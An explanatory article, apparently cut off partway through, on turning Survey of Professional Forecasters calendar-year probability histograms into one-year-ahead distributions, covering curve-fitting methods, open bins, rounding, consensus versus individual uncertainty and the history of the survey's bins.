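# Turning calendar-year survey forecasts into one-year-ahead probability distributions, and comparing them with model forecasts

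## What the surveys ask and why the horizon keeps changing

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is a quarterly survey in which economists at banks, universities and consultancies predict growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US survey in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (the Philadelphia Fed) took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey for the euro area since 1999. About 40 people answer the US survey in a typical round, and a little under 60 answer the European one, according to *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022).

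Respondents in both surveys give point forecasts, which are single numbers such as 2.5 percent, and density forecasts, which are full probability distributions for a future value. The density forecasts make the two surveys unusually useful because a central bank can see how likely forecasters think high inflation is, and a researcher can compare them with the distributions from a statistical model.

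US survey respondents give probabilities for named calendar years. These are fixed-event forecasts, and their horizon (the time from the forecast to the end of the named period) shortens with each survey round. Models usually produce fixed-horizon forecasts, which always cover the same distance ahead, such as the next four quarters. Comparing the two requires converting the survey forecasts to a fixed horizon in several steps, each of which needs an assumption.

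### One respondent's form

The second-quarter 2024 form for the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) contains a grid for real GDP growth. Its rows are eleven ranges, or bins, from "9.0 percent or more" down to a decline of more than 5.1 percent. The top and bottom bins are called open bins because they have no outer limit. The grid has one column for growth in 2024, one for 2025, and two more for 2026 and 2027 that respondents fill in only if they normally forecast that far ahead. Respondents write a probability in each bin, and each column must add up to 100.

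A second grid covers the GDP price index, which tracks the prices of everything the country produces. This grid has ten bins, most of them half a percentage point wide, and columns for only the current and next year. The bins in both grids have changed several times since the survey began in 1968.

Growth in these two grids means annual-average growth, the change from one calendar year's average level to the next year's. This measure partly reflects growth during the earlier year. Suppose GDP is 100, 101, 102 and 103 in the four quarters of one year and then stays at 103 throughout the next. The yearly averages are 101.5 and 103, so annual-average growth in the second year is about 1.5 percent, all of it due to growth during the first year.

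For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the Philadelphia Fed instead asks about Q4/Q4 growth, the change from one fourth quarter to the next. It does so in two further grids, one for the consumer price index (CPI) and one for the price index of personal consumption expenditures (PCE). In the GDP example, Q4/Q4 growth for the second year would be zero. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) warns users about the difference between the two definitions, which are easy to confuse because the core PCE grid and the GDP price grid have similar bins and sit close together on the same form.

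Point forecasts are easy to convert to a one-year-ahead figure because US respondents give them for the current quarter and each of the next four. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecasts of GDP growth for the four quarters from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2027 were 2.3, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 percent at annual rates, which compound to about 2.2 percent over the year. The probability grids for growth and inflation have no quarterly breakdown, so they can't be converted this way.

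The ECB avoids part of the problem by asking for both calendar-year and rolling-horizon densities. Its respondents give point forecasts and probabilities for the current calendar year and the next two, for a longer-term horizon, and for two "rolling" horizons. The ECB's *SPF dataset description* defines the shorter rolling horizon as the month or quarter one year after the latest available observation. A respondent whose newest GDP figure is for the third quarter of 2025 therefore gives a distribution for growth to the third quarter of 2026. Because statistics appear with a lag, this target is one year ahead of the data but rather less than a year from the day the respondent fills in the form.

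### From a filled-in grid to a calibrated forecast

A respondent asked about inflation in the current year might assign a probability of 5 percent to the range 1.5 to 1.9 percent, 20 percent to 2.0 to 2.4, 45 percent to 2.5 to 2.9, 25 percent to 3.0 to 3.4, and 5 percent to 3.5 to 3.9. This is a histogram forecast, which is a density forecast given as probabilities for a list of ranges.

In the strict sense, a density is a curve whose area over any interval equals the probability of that interval. If our respondent thinks every value between 2.5 and 3.0 is equally likely, the height of the curve there is the 45 percent probability divided by the width of the interval, 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9 per percentage point. The cumulative distribution gives the probability of an outcome at or below a value, which for this respondent is 25 percent at 2.5 and 70 percent at 3.0.

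Averaging all respondents' probabilities bin by bin yields the consensus histogram. If a second person puts 25 percent on the 2.5 to 2.9 bin where the first put 45, the consensus of the two is 35. The real consensus for the price question in the first quarter of 2026, from the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026), looked like this:

| GDP price inflation (annual average, percent) | Probability for 2026 | Probability for 2027 |
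|---|---|---|
| 4.0 or more | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 3.5 to 3.9 | 6.71 | 2.57 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 19.63 | 11.92 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | 39.35 | 28.99 |
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 21.18 | 34.41 |
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 8.48 | 14.36 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.57 |
| 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Below 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If inflation turns out to be 3.0, our single respondent's PIT is 0.70. If the outcome falls inside a bin, the histogram alone does not determine the PIT, because it does not show how much of the bin's probability lies below the outcome.

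Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a long run of forecasts, so a single PIT of 0.70 provides almost no evidence about it. Over 40 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster should have about ten PITs in each quarter of the range from 0 to 1. If 18 of the 40 are above 0.75, high outcomes have occurred more often than the forecaster's probabilities implied.

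### What respondents know in each round

According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, staff send out the US survey on the day the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP. Panelists have about ten days to reply, and results come out about three days later. Each round therefore normally starts with one more quarter of GDP data than the one before.

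In the first-quarter round, respondents have figures up to the fourth quarter of the previous year but none for the current year, whose first quarter is about half over. By the fourth-quarter round, the BEA has published figures for the first three quarters of the current year, and only the fourth, which is half over, is missing. In the November 2026 round, for example, the newest GDP figure was the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) plots next to the survey's median path. Respondents in that round still filled in a column for 2026.

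The schedule occasionally slips. The BEA did not release GDP for the fourth quarter of 2025 until February 20, 2026, and the Philadelphia Fed delayed its first-quarter survey from February 13 to March 6 so the panel would have the figure. Those respondents had the usual GDP data but about three more weeks of other news than a first-quarter panel normally gets.

Counting quarters understates how much of a year's growth respondents already know, because of the leftover effect in the GDP example. Write *g* for growth from one quarter to the next. Annual-average growth is then approximately

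¼ *g*(Q2 last year) + ½ *g*(Q3 last year) + ¾ *g*(Q4 last year) + *g*(Q1) + ¾ *g*(Q2) + ½ *g*(Q3) + ¼ *g*(Q4).

The weights form a triangle with its peak at the first quarter of the target year. The previous year's quarters account for 1.5 of the total weight of 4, so more than a third of the weight falls on quarters for which the BEA has already published data when the first-quarter round begins. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, use the weekly version of the same formula.

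The next table shows this for each round. The last two columns give the share of the original standard deviation that remains once the published quarters no longer add uncertainty. For simplicity, they assume that quarterly growth rates are independent, equally variable and never revised.

| Round | Last quarter with data | Weeks left in the current year | Share of weight on published quarters, current year | Remaining spread, current year | Remaining spread, next year |
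|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (mid-February) | Q4 of last year | 46 | 38% | 83% | 100% |
| Second (mid-May) | Q1 | 33 | 63% | 56% | 100% |
| Third (mid-August) | Q2 | 20 | 81% | 34% | 99% |
| Fourth (mid-November) | Q3 | 7 | 94% | 15% | 94% |

By November the current-year question is close to a question about the past. The next-year question has barely changed since February.

Q4/Q4 growth follows another timetable. It gives equal weight to the four quarters inside the year and none to the quarters before, so the share on published quarters goes 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent over the four rounds, and under the same assumption half the original spread is still there in November. Two answers on the same form about the same year can thus have quite different effective horizons. (For consumer prices the true position is somewhat better than this, because the figures come out monthly.)

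### How fast uncertainty about a fixed year shrinks

Real forecast errors roughly follow the pattern expected from the arithmetic. Krüger and Plett collected 1,307 forecasts of German GDP growth for the years 1991 to 2022, each with its exact date, and measured the horizon in weeks to the end of the target year. They then used a small model to draw a curve of the typical error (the root mean squared error) at each horizon. In the model, weekly growth depends partly on the previous week's growth, and forecasters see it with some noise. Krüger and Plett chose the model's parameters so that the curve would pass near the actual German errors.

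The error curve is almost flat beyond about 80 weeks, so a forecast made two years before the end of the target year is hardly worse than one made a year and a half before. The error falls steeply and roughly linearly between about 70 and 20 weeks, and is flat again in the last 10 weeks. It never reaches zero because the year's final GDP figure is still unknown on December 31.

The US rounds fall at very different points on this curve. The current-year question moves down the steep stretch between February and August and reaches the flat bottom in November. The next-year question starts on the flat top, at a horizon of about 98 weeks, and has begun to descend by November, at about 59 weeks. These positions are only a rough guide, because the German curve may not fit American data exactly.

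Krüger and Plett illustrate the gap with a hypothetical forecaster who, in mid-September, predicts growth of 2.1 percent for this year and 1.7 percent for next. Past German forecast errors suggest 80 percent intervals of about 1.75 to 2.45 percent for this year (±0.35 points) and −0.3 to 3.7 percent for next (±2 points). The second interval is more than five times as wide, but the usual way of announcing such forecasts ("2.1 percent this year and 1.7 percent next") does not show this. The simple arithmetic gives a ratio of about three for the August round and six for the November one, so the German ratio is within the expected range. Krüger and Plett got their intervals by regressing past errors on the horizon, which requires no survey probabilities.

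Forecasters' stated probabilities may not narrow at the same pace. In the first-quarter 2026 round, the consensus put 89 percent on GDP growth between 0.0 and 3.9 percent in 2026 and 88 percent on the same range for 2027. For GDP prices, it put 80 percent on the range from 2.0 to 3.4 percent in 2026 and 75 percent in 2027. The arithmetic suggests a clearer difference between the two years, particularly for a panel that answered three weeks late. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one round with wide bins, and a consensus histogram also includes disagreement between respondents, which may not shrink at the same rate as each respondent's own uncertainty. But it is a reason not to assume that the survey's spreads behave like past errors.

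### Who needs a constant horizon

Placed in order, the current-year histograms narrow through each year and widen again in February, when the question moves to a new year. In the simple calculation, the remaining spread rises from 15 percent of its full size in November to 83 percent the next February. This more than fivefold rise in "uncertainty" comes from the longer forecast horizon and has nothing to do with the economy. A researcher who uses this series to estimate, say, whether uncertainty holds back investment will mostly be measuring changes in the horizon.

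Central banks meet the same problem with fan charts, which use widening bands to show the distribution of inflation or growth at each horizon. Comparing survey forecasts with a statistical model also requires one distribution per horizon, because the model forecasts one, two, three or four quarters ahead regardless of when the calendar year ends. To tell whether forecasters are more worried now than they were three years ago, we likewise need two forecasts that cover the same horizon.

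Using only the first-quarter rounds is an easy way to avoid the changing horizon. Clements and colleagues point out that these rounds give an annual series of histograms with a horizon of roughly one year. But this discards three quarters of the data from a survey whose history is already short, and they note that some analyses require a quarterly series.

According to the ECB, rolling horizons are better for tracking how perceptions of risk and uncertainty change, while calendar-year point forecasts are easy to compare with other surveys and with ECB staff projections.

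Fixed-event forecasts are also much better for following revisions. Clements and colleagues count eight US histograms for inflation in 2016, the first from early 2015 and the last from late 2016. All eight concern the same number, so any change between them reflects a change in views or in who answered. Over the four rounds from November 2025 to August 2026, the median US forecast of Q4/Q4 CPI inflation in 2026 went from 2.8 to 2.6, then to 3.5 and 3.6 percent. The jump between the first- and second-quarter surveys is clear here, but it would have been blurred in a one-year-ahead series, because the window drops a quarter and adds a new one each round.

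In a euro area example published by the ECB (2023), the average forecast of inflation in 2016 fell from 1.69 percent in early 2014 to 1.06 percent a year later, recovered slightly, and then dropped to 0.25 percent by the second quarter of 2016. Economists use these revisions to learn what forecasters respond to. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate mattered most for short-term forecasts.

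To build a quarterly series of one-year-ahead distributions from the US survey, an analyst must first turn each histogram into a continuous distribution and make histograms with different bins comparable. The analyst must then combine the current-year and next-year distributions, using weights taken from the calendar or estimated from past outcomes. Alternatively, the analyst can skip the histograms and build a distribution from point forecasts and their past errors. The survey and model forecasts must then be matched on target, information date and data version. After that, the analyst can check the result against what happened and assess whether the survey or the model forecast better.

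## From binned probabilities to a continuous distribution

A histogram does not show how probability is distributed within each bin. Analysts have to make an assumption about this before they can calculate a standard deviation, find an exact PIT or compare the forecast with a model's density. Most fit a smooth curve to the reported probabilities.

### Fitting at the bin edges

The analyst first adds up the probabilities from the lowest bin to the highest (the US form lists the highest first). For the respondent from the previous section, who put 5, 20, 45, 25 and 5 percent on the five bins from 1.5–1.9 to 3.5–3.9, the running totals are 5 percent at 2.0, 25 at 2.5, 70 at 3.0, 95 at 3.5 and 100 at 4.0. The analyst then picks a family of distributions and finds the member whose cumulative probabilities are closest to these totals.

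Closeness normally means least squares. Write *s*ᵢ for the edges between bins, *P*ᵢ for the reported cumulative probability at each edge, and *F*(*s*; θ) for the cumulative distribution of the chosen family with parameters θ. The fitted parameters are the values of θ that minimise

Σᵢ [*F*(*s*ᵢ; θ) − *P*ᵢ]²

For a normal distribution, θ consists of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and *F*(*s*ᵢ; θ) equals Φ((*s*ᵢ − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A numerical search finds the minimum. The ten bins of the US price grid give nine edges to fit.

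Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, fit the curve at the bin edges because the respondent's answers give the cumulative probability there directly. Our respondent gives 25 percent to values below 2.5, however the probability is spread within each bin. To fit a density curve to the histogram's bars, an analyst would first have to assume where in each bin the probability sits, for example at the midpoint. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) makes the same point about household inflation surveys, whose histograms determine the cumulative distribution only at the bin edges.

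Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, use a variant that also needs no midpoints. They match the probability of each bin, *F*(*s*ᵢ) − *F*(*s*ᵢ₋₁), instead of the running total. The two versions can give slightly different answers when the curve fits badly, because a misfit in one bin can carry over into the running totals above it.

The printed labels leave a gap between 2.4 and 2.5, so the edge between the two bins has to be chosen first. The calculations here put it at 2.5. Putting it at 2.45 instead, to allow for rounding in published inflation rates, lowers the mean by 0.05 points and leaves the spread unchanged.

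### One histogram, several answers

The simplest alternative to a fitted curve is to place all of each bin's probability at its midpoint. If *p*ₖ is the probability of bin *k* and *m*ₖ is its midpoint, the mean is Σ *p*ₖ*m*ₖ and the variance is Σ *p*ₖ(*m*ₖ − mean)². For our respondent, the midpoints are 1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 3.25 and 3.75, the mean is 2.775, the variance is 0.212 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

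Spreading the probability evenly within each bin leaves the mean unchanged. It adds the variance within a bin of width *w*, which is *w*²/12, or 0.021 here, and raises the standard deviation to 0.48.

Both figures are probably a little too high. If the respondent's real distribution is bell-shaped, the probability in an outer bin lies mostly on the side nearer the distribution's centre, so placing it all at the bin's midpoint puts it too far out. *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting* (D'Amico and Orphanides, 2008) therefore subtracts *w*²/12 from both variances, an adjustment known as Sheppard's correction. This lowers the midpoint figure to 0.44.

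A normal curve fitted to the cumulative probabilities at the bin edges has a mean of 2.78 and a standard deviation of 0.43. It puts 3.5, 25.8, 69.5 and 95.3 percent below the four inner edges, compared with the reported 5, 25, 70 and 95 percent. The generalised beta distribution has fixed endpoints and two shape parameters, so it can be skewed in either direction. Fitted with endpoints at 1.5 and 4.0, it has a mean of 2.78 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

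The table adds a second invented respondent, who put 80 percent on 2.5–2.9, 20 percent on 3.0–3.4 and nothing elsewhere.

| Method | Five bins: mean | Five bins: standard deviation | Two bins: mean | Two bins: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 2.78 | 0.46 | 2.85 | 0.20 |
| Midpoint with Sheppard's correction | 2.78 | 0.44 | 2.85 | 0.14 |
| Uniform within bins | 2.78 | 0.48 | 2.85 | 0.25 |
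| Normal | 2.78 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Generalised beta | 2.78 | 0.41 | no unique fit | no unique fit |
| Triangle | not used | not used | 2.87 | 0.15 |

For the five-bin answer, the choice of method makes little difference. The means agree, and the largest standard deviation is about a sixth larger than the smallest. D'Amico and Orphanides found similar results in US inflation data from 1968 to 2006. The means were virtually indistinguishable, the uniform method gave somewhat higher average uncertainty, and the midpoint and normal methods were very close to each other. The method matters more for the two-bin answer, which we discuss below.

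### Choosing a shape

The midpoint method is fine for a mean, and for a rough standard deviation if the bins are narrow relative to the spread, but not for a PIT. With all of the middle bin's probability at 2.75, the PIT jumps from 0.25 for an outcome of 2.7 to 0.70 for an outcome of 2.8. The uniform method and the normal curve both give about 0.43 for an outcome of 2.7, so either will do for outcomes near the centre of the histogram.

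The distributions differ a good deal in the tails. The uniform and beta distributions give zero probability to any bin the respondent left empty, so an outcome of 4.2 would count as impossible. The normal distribution gives values above 4.2 a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Its density at 4.2 is small but positive, so a score based on the logarithm of the density is still finite, which it would not be if the density were zero.

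Many answers are asymmetric, which a normal curve cannot capture. Engelberg, Manski and Williams therefore proposed the beta distribution, which suits an individual answer that is skewed, covers at least three bins and puts no probability in the open-ended bins. But the asymmetry in a single answer may not mean much. D'Amico and Orphanides tried more flexible curves and went back to the normal because they could not tell real asymmetry from the effects of rounding. Knüppel and Pavlova also use the normal for respondents who fill three or more bins, since they want only the mean and variance and the fit is robust.

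Ganics and colleagues used the consensus histogram, in which individual forecasters' rounding partly averages out and which gives a more flexible curve more detail to fit. They fitted both a normal and a skew *t* distribution to 142 quarterly US surveys from 1981 to 2020. The skew *t* has four parameters, for location, scale and the weight of each tail, and it includes the normal as a limiting case. The fitted skew *t* curves were mostly skewed towards low growth and high inflation, and the current-year curves were more skewed than the next-year ones.

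Even so, they found little average gain from using the skew *t* instead of the normal. The exception was the Great Recession of 2007–2009, when the skew *t* appeared to fit better. An analyst may therefore be able to use the normal by default and check the skew *t* whenever the consensus is visibly lopsided. But policymakers care most about those quarters, and a long average includes few of them.

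All these methods produce a single curve and don't show how well the answers determine it. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, model the whole panel together. In their model, each respondent's belief is a weighted average of two normal curves, and the reported probabilities are a noisy version of that belief, with some small probabilities reported as zero. The respondents belong to an unknown number of types, which may differ in their means, their spreads or how roughly they report. When a respondent's answer reveals little, the model also uses the answers of similar respondents to estimate that person's belief. It produces a range of plausible curves for each person, which is wide where the answer is uninformative.

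Bassetti and colleagues prove that, as the panel grows, their method recovers the process that generates the answers even if some of the detailed assumptions are wrong. But this result covers respondents' cumulative distributions only at the bin edges. Between the edges and in the open bins, the assumed curve still matters, and they recommend checking other choices. On US data from 1982 to 2022, the generalised beta gave a lower level of uncertainty but similar movements over time. The Bayesian method is worth the extra computing for someone who studies individual respondents and wants error bands, but it is probably unnecessary for a consensus density.

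### Open bins

An open bin has no midpoint, so anyone using the midpoint, uniform or beta method must first give it an outer edge. Researchers usually make the bin as wide as its neighbour, as D'Amico and Orphanides do, or twice as wide, as Knüppel and Pavlova do. Clements and colleagues describe this practice as ad hoc. Ganics and colleagues avoid the decision by fitting normal and skew *t* curves, which extend to infinity, so the fitted tail determines how the probability spreads beyond the last edge.

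Analysts can also draw random values directly from each respondent's histogram without fitting a curve, as *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) does with the ECB survey. They still have to decide how far the open-ended bins extend.

In most rounds, the choice of where to end an open bin has little effect. The US consensus for 2026 inflation in the previous section puts 2.27 percent of its probability in the top bin, "4.0 or more". By the midpoint method, its standard deviation is 0.61 if that bin ends at 4.5 and 0.62 if it ends at 5.0. Individual answers are more sensitive to the choice. Bassetti and colleagues report that before 1992 the share of US respondents using an open bin reached 70 percent for growth and 90 percent for inflation in some surveys. Since then the share has averaged about 20 percent, with peaks of 40 percent or more.

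As euro area inflation climbed in 2022, many respondents to the ECB survey put a lot of probability in the top inflation bin, which was open-ended and began at 5 percent. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, closes this bin at 10.62 percent, the highest annual inflation rate in the sample. With this limit, the average one-year-ahead forecast in the fourth quarter of 2022 was 5.01 percent, which is inside the open bin. Vansteenberghe excludes that round from the main estimates and treats the measured uncertainty for 2022–2023 as only an order of magnitude.

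Suppose a respondent from that period put a 10 percent probability on 3.5 to 4.0, 20 percent on 4.0 to 4.5, 30 percent on 4.5 to 5.0, and the remaining 40 percent on 5.0 or more.

| Treatment of the top bin | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, closed at 5.5 (same width) | 4.75 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint, closed at 6.0 (twice the width) | 4.85 | 0.60 |
| Midpoint, closed at 10.62 | 5.77 | 1.69 |
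| Normal curve fitted at the edges | 4.84 | 0.64 |

The same answer yields a standard deviation of 0.50 or 1.69, and we can't tell from the answer which is nearer the truth. The change in the mean equals the probability in the open bin times the change in its assumed midpoint. Moving the bin's assumed endpoint from 6.0 to 10.62 raises the midpoint by 2.31 points, and with 40 percent of the probability in that bin, the mean rises by 0.92 points.

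Fitting a normal curve avoids choosing an edge for the top bin, but it assumes that the right tail mirrors the left one. Under that assumption, the probability in the top bin has an average value of 5.45, almost the same as the 5.5 given by the double-width rule. A curve with a long right tail could match the stated 10, 30 and 60 percent just as well and give a much larger standard deviation. Closing the bin at the historical maximum relies on a value that is known only afterwards.

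Some summary statistics depend less than the standard deviation on where the open bin is assumed to end. If the probability is spread evenly within the closed bins, this respondent's median is 4.83 wherever the open bin ends. Clements and colleagues point out that the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is also unaffected unless an open bin holds more than a quarter of the probability. This respondent's open bin holds 40 percent, so the 75th percentile depends on the assumed endpoint.

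Manzan (2021), in *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?*, uses respondents' point forecasts to handle a similar case. In the first quarter of 2009, many respondents to the ECB survey put high probability on euro-area growth of −1 percent or lower, the lowest bin available. (The ECB moved that limit down to −6 percent in the next round.) Manzan replaces these answers with triangular distributions centred on each respondent's point forecast. This still assumes a shape and treats the point forecast as the centre of the distribution, but the location comes from the forecaster.

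Bassetti and colleagues show the same kind of gap in one US respondent's answer from late 2008, which put 80 percent on the lowest inflation bin for 2009. Their range of plausible curves for that respondent is much wider in the left tail than anywhere else. With a simpler method, it is sensible to compute the results under two closing rules and to distrust the standard deviation if the results differ much.

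### Rounding and answers with one or two bins

A respondent who fills *k* neighbouring bins gives only *k* − 1 edges at which the cumulative probability lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent. The normal and beta distributions each have two parameters, so they need at least three bins. With only two bins, a narrower normal curve matches the zeros on either side better, so the search shrinks it to a spike of zero width at the edge between the bins. The earlier table shows this result as 3.00 and 0.00.

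Such answers are common at short horizons. D'Amico and Orphanides found that in US surveys from 1992 on, almost 60 percent of respondents used just one or two bins at a horizon of one quarter. At eight quarters, about 60 percent used four or more.

The standard remedy is a symmetric triangle, which Knüppel and Pavlova take from Engelberg, Manski and Williams. If a respondent uses one bin, the triangle covers exactly that bin. With two neighbouring bins of equal width, it covers all of the more probable bin and reaches some distance *t* into the other. If the less probable bin holds probability *q*, the geometry requires

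2 [*t* / (*w* + *t*)]² = *q*

so that *t* = *w**r* / (1 − *r*), with *r* = √(*q*/2). For the 80/20 respondent, *q* is 0.2, *r* is 0.316 and *t* is 0.23. The triangle runs from 2.5 to 3.23. Its standard deviation is its base divided by √24, or 0.15. When the two probabilities are equal, the triangle covers both bins in full. Knüppel and Pavlova drop two-bin answers in which the bins do not touch.

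The triangle gives a usable number, but rounding makes its accuracy hard to judge. D'Amico and Orphanides report that almost 80 percent of two-bin answers consist entirely of multiples of 10, while only half of answers spread over five or more bins consist of multiples of 5 or 10.

A forecaster with one-point bins might put 50 percent in the bin on each side of 3.0. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10 percent, the next bin out on each side could hold almost 5 percent. A normal distribution with those tails has a standard deviation of about 0.6. From the reported 50-50 split, the triangle gives 0.41, the midpoint method 0.5 and the fitted normal zero. Dropping answers that use few bins would not help, because it would remove the confident forecasters and make the estimate of average uncertainty too high.

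D'Amico and Orphanides use another method to estimate average uncertainty across the panel. In each quarter, they fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the individual variances. They count respondents who use only one or two bins as having small variances but do not use the unreliable values themselves. They then calculate average uncertainty from the fitted curve. This method works for the average but can't estimate a particular respondent's uncertainty.

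Coarse bins can also make measured uncertainty change when the forecaster's uncertainty has not. Manzan describes a forecaster who thinks growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3 percent, and after good news moves the whole range up to 2.5 to 3.5. The forecaster first puts 100 percent in one bin, then 50 percent in each of two. The range is as wide as before, but the triangle's standard deviation doubles from 0.20 to 0.41. Something similar may have happened in late 2003, after the BEA announced third-quarter US growth of 7.2 percent at an annual rate. Of the 20 respondents Manzan followed from the third-quarter survey to the fourth, 13 reported wider distributions for the same year, even though they should have known more about it by then.

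Rounding seems to distort the spread computed from a histogram more than it harms forecast accuracy. In *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, Clements (2021) studied a separate US question about the probability that GDP will fall. More than half of the answers for the current quarter were multiples of 10. Forecasters who rounded more were less accurate, but simulations suggested that the rounding itself contributed little to their errors. Rounding may matter more in the histograms, where changing a 4 percent tail to zero directly affects the variance.

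### The consensus or each respondent

An analyst can fit one curve to the consensus histogram, or fit a curve to every respondent and average the resulting variances. The two give different answers. Write μᵢ and σᵢ² for the mean and variance of respondent *i*'s distribution, μ̄ for the average of the means and *N* for the number of respondents. The variance of the consensus is then

(1/*N*) Σ σᵢ² + (1/*N*) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

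The first part is the average individual variance. The second is disagreement, the variance of the respondents' means.

Suppose Anna puts 25, 50 and 25 percent on the bins centred at 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, and Ben puts the same probabilities on the bins centred at 2.75, 3.25 and 3.75. Each forecast has a variance of 0.125 by the midpoint method. Their means are 2.25 and 3.25, each half a point from the average, so disagreement, the variance of the means, is 0.25. The consensus puts 12.5, 25, 25, 25 and 12.5 percent on the five bins. Its variance is 0.375, the sum of the average individual variance and disagreement. Its standard deviation is 0.61, compared with 0.35 for each forecaster.

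If Anna and Ben both move to a mean of 2.75 in the next round and keep the same shape, the variance of the consensus drops from 0.375 to 0.125, even though neither has become more certain. Clements and colleagues therefore warn against using the spread of the consensus as a measure of uncertainty, and cite work by Wallis in which changes in the spread mainly reflected disagreement. In the ECB data on one-year-ahead inflation, Vansteenberghe attributes 73 percent of the total variance to individual uncertainty. Disagreement accounts for the smaller share, but it can still cause much of the change in total variance from one round to the next.

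The decomposition is exact only if everyone answers on the same bins and the analyst takes the means from the same histograms as the variances. Researchers often use respondents' point forecasts instead of those means, which makes the decomposition approximate. Fitting curves adds another small discrepancy, because a normal curve fitted to the consensus histogram can have a different variance from the histogram itself.

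For the 2026 US inflation consensus, for example, the midpoint method with a double-width top bin gives a standard deviation of 0.62, while the normal curve fitted at the bin edges gives 0.55. The panel put 39 percent on the 2.5–2.9 bin, compared with 35 percent under the curve, and 2.3 percent on 4.0 or more, compared with 1 percent. Averaging the forecasts of confident and unsure forecasters tends to produce this sharp peak with fat tails, which a normal curve can't reproduce.

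Averaging can also distort asymmetry. Vansteenberghe shows that averaging the histograms of two forecasters who both see more risk of high inflation can produce one that shows more risk of low inflation, and so computes every statistic separately for each respondent.

Fitting each respondent separately is the right way to measure how uncertain forecasters are, despite the sparse answers. The consensus makes more sense when the aim is a single density to compare with a model's forecast. Someone who can't tell in advance whether Anna or Ben is right should treat their disagreement as part of the uncertainty about inflation. The consensus also nearly always has probability in more than three bins, so the fit rarely fails.

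## When the survey's bins change from one year to another

All the methods in the previous section start from the edges of the bins, which the organisers of the US survey have moved many times since 1968. Looking up the right edges for each round is tedious but straightforward. Forecasters also appear to report wider distributions when the bins are wider, which is a harder problem. When the bins change, measured uncertainty can jump from one quarter to the next even if forecasters are as unsure as before.

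### The US bins since 1968

The Philadelphia Fed's documentation lists seven successive sets of bins for the price question. All figures are percentage changes, and widths are for the closed bins only.

| Rounds | Bins per year | Width | Top bin | Bottom bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968Q4–1973Q1 | 15 | 1 | 10 or more | below −3 |
| 1973Q2–1974Q3 | 15 | 1 | 12 or more | below −1 |
| 1974Q4–1981Q2 | 15 | 1 | 16 or more | below 3 |
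| 1981Q3–1985Q1 | 6 | 2 | 12 or more | below 4 |
| 1985Q2–1991Q4 | 6 | 2 | 10 or more | below 2 |
| 1992Q1–2013Q4 | 10 | 1 | 8 or more | below 0 |
| 2014Q1 onwards | 10 | 0.5 | 4 or more | below 0 |

The most drastic redesign was in 1981Q3. Before then, respondents assigned probabilities to 15 bins for a single year. Afterwards, they did so for both the current and the next year, with six bins for each. The changes in 1973, 1974 and 1985 kept the bin width the same and shifted all the bins up or down.

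The output question has a similar history. The last row comes from the form in the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

| Rounds | Target | Bins per year | Width | Top bin | Bottom bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968Q4–1981Q2 | Nominal GNP | 15 | 1 | as for prices | as for prices |
| 1981Q3–1991Q4 | Real GNP | 6 | 2 | 6 or more | below −2 |
| 1992Q1–2009Q1 | Real GDP | 10 | 1 | 6 or more | below −2 |
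| 2009Q2–2020Q1 | Real GDP | 11 | 1 | 6 or more | below −3 |
| 2020Q2–2024Q1 | Real GDP | 11 | 1 to 6 | 16 or more | below −12 |
| 2024Q2 onwards | Real GDP | 11 | 1 to about 2 | 9 or more | below −5.1 |

The pandemic forced the change of 2020Q2. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the panel expected GDP to fall by 5.6 percent that year, which on the old grid lay far inside the bottom bin. The new bins were much wider towards the ends than in the middle, and in 2024 the Philadelphia Fed narrowed only the outer ones:

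| 2020Q2–2024Q1 | Width | 2024Q2 onwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 or more | open | 9.0 or more | open |
| 10.0 to 15.9 | 6 | 7.0 to 8.9 | 2 |
| 7.0 to 9.9 | 3 | 5.5 to 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | 3 | 4.0 to 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 to 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1 |
| 0.0 to 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 to 1.4 | 1.5 |
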